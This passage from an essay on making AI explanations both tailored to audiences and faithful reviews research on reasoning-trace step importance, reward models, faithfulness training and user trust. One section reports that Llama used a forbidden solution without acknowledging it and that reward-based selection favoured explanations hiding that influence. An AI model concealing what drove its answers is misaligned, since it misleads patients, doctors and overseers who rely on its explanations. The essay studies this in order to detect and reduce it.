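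*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, describes a similar dilemma. Explanations that closely follow a model's internal workings can seem opaque or arbitrary to users, while those based on how people normally explain things are easier to use but may have little to do with what the model did.

### Choosing what to leave out

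A tailored explanation clearly has to leave out most of what the model did. Even a reasoning trace, which is far shorter than a record of the model's activations, can have more than a thousand steps. But leaving things out doesn't make an explanation unfaithful. A doctor can faithfully tell a patient that smoking damaged his lungs without describing most of what happened in them.

It is harder to choose what to keep. A developer who wants to shorten a trace for patients has to know which steps affected the answer, and reading the trace may not be enough to find out. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by having the model continue its reasoning 50 times from each point in the trace:

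importance = P(same final answer after the step) − P(same final answer before the step)

In one geometry problem, two steps in the model's reasoning suggested a possible mistake, and they look equally important on the page. The model's chance of reaching its eventual answer did not change after the step about an error in the problem setup, but it rose from about 52% to 94% after the step about an error in the coordinates of point A.

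Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps met this standard in their main test, which used a small Qwen model. They then trained other language models to find these steps from the text. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential when the trace led to a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% were when it led to a right one. Measurement noise would have limited a perfect model to roughly 61% and 72%, respectively.

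In a related study, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 participants reasoning traces for easy mathematics problems and asked which of four earlier steps would change a later step if it were removed. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one problem, a man runs several 60-metre sprints, and the later step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the step that restated the problem.

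That result is weaker evidence about answers than about traces. Removing the filler phrase changed the next sentence, but these problems were all easy for the models, which might have reached the same answer anyway. Du and colleagues recognise that their measure is also limited, because it can assign zero importance to a step that is essential to the argument if the model would almost certainly have reached the same answer another way. A patient who wants to follow the argument needs that step, but someone who wants to know what changed the model's answer does not.

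Readers therefore only partly determine what an explanation can leave out. A patient's knowledge and needs should determine how much the explanation covers and how it is worded. But the reasons that decided the answer depend on the system, and a developer has to identify them by experiment before cutting anything. Wallis and Shortliffe's program avoided this problem because it could only select from a chain of causes its builders had already entered.

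### What happens when approval is the reward

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested the premise about rewards. They gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solution, but told it not to use the solutions. When they replaced the relevant solution with an unrelated one, accuracy fell by 18.1 percentage points. The share of explanations that acknowledged using the book changed by only 1.6 points, so the model was mostly using the solution without mentioning it.

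The reward models scored Llama's responses in place of a human judge, using only the prompt and the response. On average, they gave lower scores to right answers that acknowledged using the book than to those that did not. Ferreira and colleagues then had Llama write 16 responses to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share acknowledging the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

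Those figures alone don't show that the model relied on the book more, because selection also raised accuracy when the solution was missing, and the advantage of having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The evidence is clearer in a second task, where Llama had to choose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's occupation and was told not to rely on stereotypes. Choosing the highest-scoring response increased the effect of the occupation on its answers from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while the share of explanations acknowledging it rose by only 7 points.

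A reward based only on the text can favour explanations that hide what influenced the answer. This would also happen if everyone got the same explanation, so tailoring isn't the cause. But tailoring could add to the harm, because a system that knew its readers could leave out different things for each of them. It might not tell a patient that its confidence is low, or a doctor that a test is missing. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about systems that choose explanations for their effect on the user.

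Developers can change the reward. Ferreira and colleagues also gave the reward model information about what Llama would have answered without the forbidden clue, so that it could penalise explanations that concealed the clue's influence. This reduced misleading explanations in both tasks, but it requires knowing which clue to remove. Siegel and colleagues also warn that if developers reward faithfulness and human approval together, models could learn to be faithful except when people would disapprove of their real reasons.

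### Short explanations that are still true

The argument also assumes that an explanation has to be complete to be faithful. Rudin relied on a version of this assumption in arguing that explanations of black-box models, whose workings people cannot inspect, "must be wrong", and that people should therefore not use such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that scientists have long used idealizations, deliberate distortions that make a theory more useful. The question is then which distortions are acceptable. Ignoring air resistance, for example, gives good predictions for a falling stone and bad ones for a feather.

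An explanation can also be short without distorting anything. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a rover on Mars that returns to base before going to observe a sandstorm. Its operator asks why it doesn't go straight there. The rover could answer that it needs a new battery pack to observe the storm for 30 minutes. If the operator designed its planning software and knows the packs, it could give only the number of the pack it is carrying. Both explanations are true, and both imply that the rover would have gone straight there with a better pack.

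The method treats the user's understanding as a copy of the robot's model with some facts missing. Any plan that works in the full model also works in the copy, but the copy allows some plans that would fail in reality. To answer the user, the program searches for the smallest set of missing facts that rules out the plan the user suggested.

In a simplified example, the rover has to collect a rock sample, and the operator may be unaware of up to four facts: whether the battery is above 25%, above 50% or above 75%, and whether the rover's storage is full. There are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of facts he might know, but the rover doesn't have to work out which is right. Collecting a sample requires a charge above 75%, and this rules out his plan whatever else he knows. More generally, Sreedharan and colleagues show that an explanation that works for someone missing more facts also works for someone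 missing only some of them. The expert may hear something he already knows, but he won't be told anything false.

This is a good reply to the claim that a short explanation must be unfaithful. It does not solve the problem for language models, because the rover chooses from an explicit list of facts and rules, which a language model lacks. The method also assumes that users are uninformed rather than mistaken. A patient may believe something false about tuberculosis, and telling them a true fact may not correct that belief.

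### A check that compares predictions

In the earlier check, readers name the fact that would change the answer. The two explanations of the rover's route suggest extending this check to a list of possible changes. Readers of the lay and expert versions should make the same predictions about how each change would affect the answer.

For the patient whose record mentions his brother's tuberculosis, the doctor's explanation attributes the diagnosis to this household contact, since the fever and bloody cough also fit pneumonia and bronchitis. Suppose a developer is considering two versions for the patient. One cites his brother's illness, and the other cites only his fever and bloody cough, which is simpler and avoids mentioning a relative. Suppose also that the referral letter contains the note "TB?", which none of the three versions mentions, and that deleting the note would change the system's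 answer from tuberculosis to pneumonia.

The table shows whether the system would still put tuberculosis first after each change to the record, and what a reader of each version would predict.

| Change to the record | System's answer | Doctor's version | Patient's version citing the brother | Patient's version citing symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother never had tuberculosis | Changes | Changes | Changes | Stays |
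| No blood in the cough | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes |
| No fever | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes |
| Note "TB?" deleted | Changes | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The version citing the brother leads to the same four predictions as the doctor's, so tailoring has done no harm. The version citing symptoms leads to the same prediction as the doctor's only about the note, and that prediction is wrong. A developer could find the mismatch by comparing the two columns of predictions, without running the system again.

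But agreement between versions doesn't show that they are faithful. The doctor's version and the one citing the brother each lead to three correct predictions but leave out the note's influence. So the developer also has to compare the predictions with what the system does, and include some changes that no version of the explanation mentions.

The patient does not need to make as many predictions as the doctor. A doctor may be able to predict the effect of a raised white cell count, while the patient can answer "I can't tell", because his version can be incomplete without being false. But he should be able to predict the effect of a deciding reason, such as his brother's illness, because every version should include it. Predictions should also cover large changes in confidence, since a version can get the top diagnosis right but wrongly imply that the system is nearly certain of it.

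A doctor might predict correctly from medical training alone, so the developer should also collect predictions from people who haven't read an explanation. Having the same people predict from both versions would help separate the effect of the wording from that of their knowledge. Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors, which makes it cheaper to test many changes, but finding out how patients understand the text requires testing it with patients.

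A model's answers can vary from run to run and with the wording of the prompt, which complicates the check. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work in which adding "Please answer this question" could make a model perform worse. The developer should therefore run each altered record several times and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Even if two versions agree on 20 randomly chosen changes, they could still disagree on up to about 14% of such changes. Passing the check is also evidence only about changes like the ones tested, and the next referral letter may contain something nobody thought to test.

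### Whether faithfulness carries over to other styles

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model that learns to explain itself faithfully in one style stays faithful in others. They used two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three tasks: judging whether social media posts are positive or negative, deciding how two sentences are related, and sorting news stories by topic.

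To create training examples, the researchers blanked out each word in a text in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". They then used it to write explanations in three styles: naming the word, rewriting the sentence with the word blanked out, or replacing it with a word such as "love" that should reverse the classification. An explanation counted as faithful if making the indicated change to the text changed the model's answer.

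For the larger model on social media posts, training in each style raised the share of faithful explanations in that style:

| Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blanking it out | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replacing it | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training also carried over between styles. On the posts, a model trained only to name the word became better at blanking it out and at replacing it. This is encouraging because the styles require different outputs, such as a list of words or a new sentence.

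The scores after training look low partly because many answers don't depend on any single word. Blanking out the most influential word changed the untrained larger model's classification of only 30.4% of posts. With two possible classifications, blanking out any other single word in each post couldn't have changed more of them, so 25.5% is closer to the maximum than it seems.

However, on the task about related sentences, the larger model became slightly worse at blanking words out and clearly worse at replacing them. Learning to name the word also reduced its accuracy at sorting news stories from 81.5% to 59.7%, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy. If a model becomes less confident in its answers, it may change them more easily, which would raise its faithfulness score even if its explanations had not improved. This can't explain the improvement in naming words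 on the posts, where accuracy rose.

Cheah and colleagues found that training models to disclose one kind of influence barely helped with another. This need not conflict with the results of Doi and colleagues, who changed the style of the explanation while the influence remained a single word. A model could learn to explain the influence of symptoms faithfully to both patients and doctors, yet omit the note "TB?" from both explanations. Neither study compared lay and technical explanations of the same answer, so the evidence that faithfulness carries over between audiences is still indirect.

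Researchers have measured length more directly than any other aspect of tailoring. In tests by Siegel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B got higher phi-CCT scores when asked to be concise, but short explanations have an advantage on that measure when few of the inserted words matter. Concise explanations are not necessarily safer for patients, since they also mention fewer of the words that did matter. Training models to follow instructions let users control the length of explanations, but it didn't clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning what matters and leaving out what doesn't.

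### Explanations that argue both sides

A system could also include reasons to doubt its answer, which the argument about rewards predicts it would omit. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with high school graduates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Each participant saw eight difficult mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

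Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation: R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a separate model's argument that the answer was right ("one-sided" in the table), or that model's arguments for and against the answer ("two-sided").

| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers among those accepted | Judgements correct |
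|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

One-sided explanations made people accept more answers, as expected from the argument about rewards. Two-sided explanations did not change how many answers people accepted, but fewer of the accepted answers were wrong. Overall, participants judged answers equally well with two-sided explanations and with full traces.

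Palod and colleagues claim that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, compared with showing only the answer. But by that definition, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, and every kind of explanation reduced it. They acknowledge in a footnote that this group's rate was the highest, and suggest that its members knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation.

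Their claim fits one-sided explanations better if false trust means the share of all wrong answers that people accepted. That share rose from 54.2% to 58.0% with one-sided explanations, but acceptance of right answers rose much more, from 60.4% to 74.0%. Full traces left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. So the explanations contained some useful information.

The groups are too small to support firm conclusions about most of these differences. The percentages imply that the answer-only and two-sided groups each accepted 110 answers, of which 52 were wrong in the answer-only group and 45 in the two-sided group. A difference of seven answers could easily be due to chance, as could the 6.6-point difference in correct judgements.

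Before seeing each answer, participants reported whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, followed by the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0 / 29.2 | 47.4 / 51.0 | 46.7 / 54.3 |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9 / 33.3 | 61.0 / 37.3 | 51.2 / 53.6 |
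| Two-sided explanation | 61.5 / 28.6 | 64.0 / 35.7 | 56.7 / 45.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2 / 21.4 | 51.8 / 44.9 | 57.0 / 48.1 |
| Full trace | 63.6 / 33.3 | 61.7 / 41.3 | 58.9 / 43.9 |

People who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with two-sided explanations. For people who could not solve it, full traces did slightly better than two-sided explanations on both measures, although Palod and colleagues emphasise the benefit of two-sided explanations. One-sided explanations helped this group much less than the other kinds did, which is a concern because a patient reading about his own diagnosis is usually in the same position.

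These figures are even less certain than the overall ones, so they don't establish that each audience needs a different kind of explanation. For people who knew the answer, 61.5% and 76.9% are consistent with 8 and 10 correct judgements out of 13. Participants also placed themselves in these categories, so the groups may differ in confidence as well as knowledge.

Participants said one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for two-sided explanations and 56.5% for full traces. This is a reason for caution about training on approval, because rewarding high ratings would favour the kind of explanation with which people accepted the most wrong answers. The ratings are also a poor guide to faithfulness, since a different model wrote the one-sided explanations without seeing how R1 reached its answers.

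For the same reason, two-sided explanations are no more faithful. In the paper's example, R1 evaluated an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as a sign error, which R1 had not made. Such arguments may encourage readers to be careful, but a doctor would learn more from doubts about the case itself, such as the fact that nobody had confirmed the brother's tuberculosis. The developer could then correct that entry in the record, run the system again, and see whether its answer changes.
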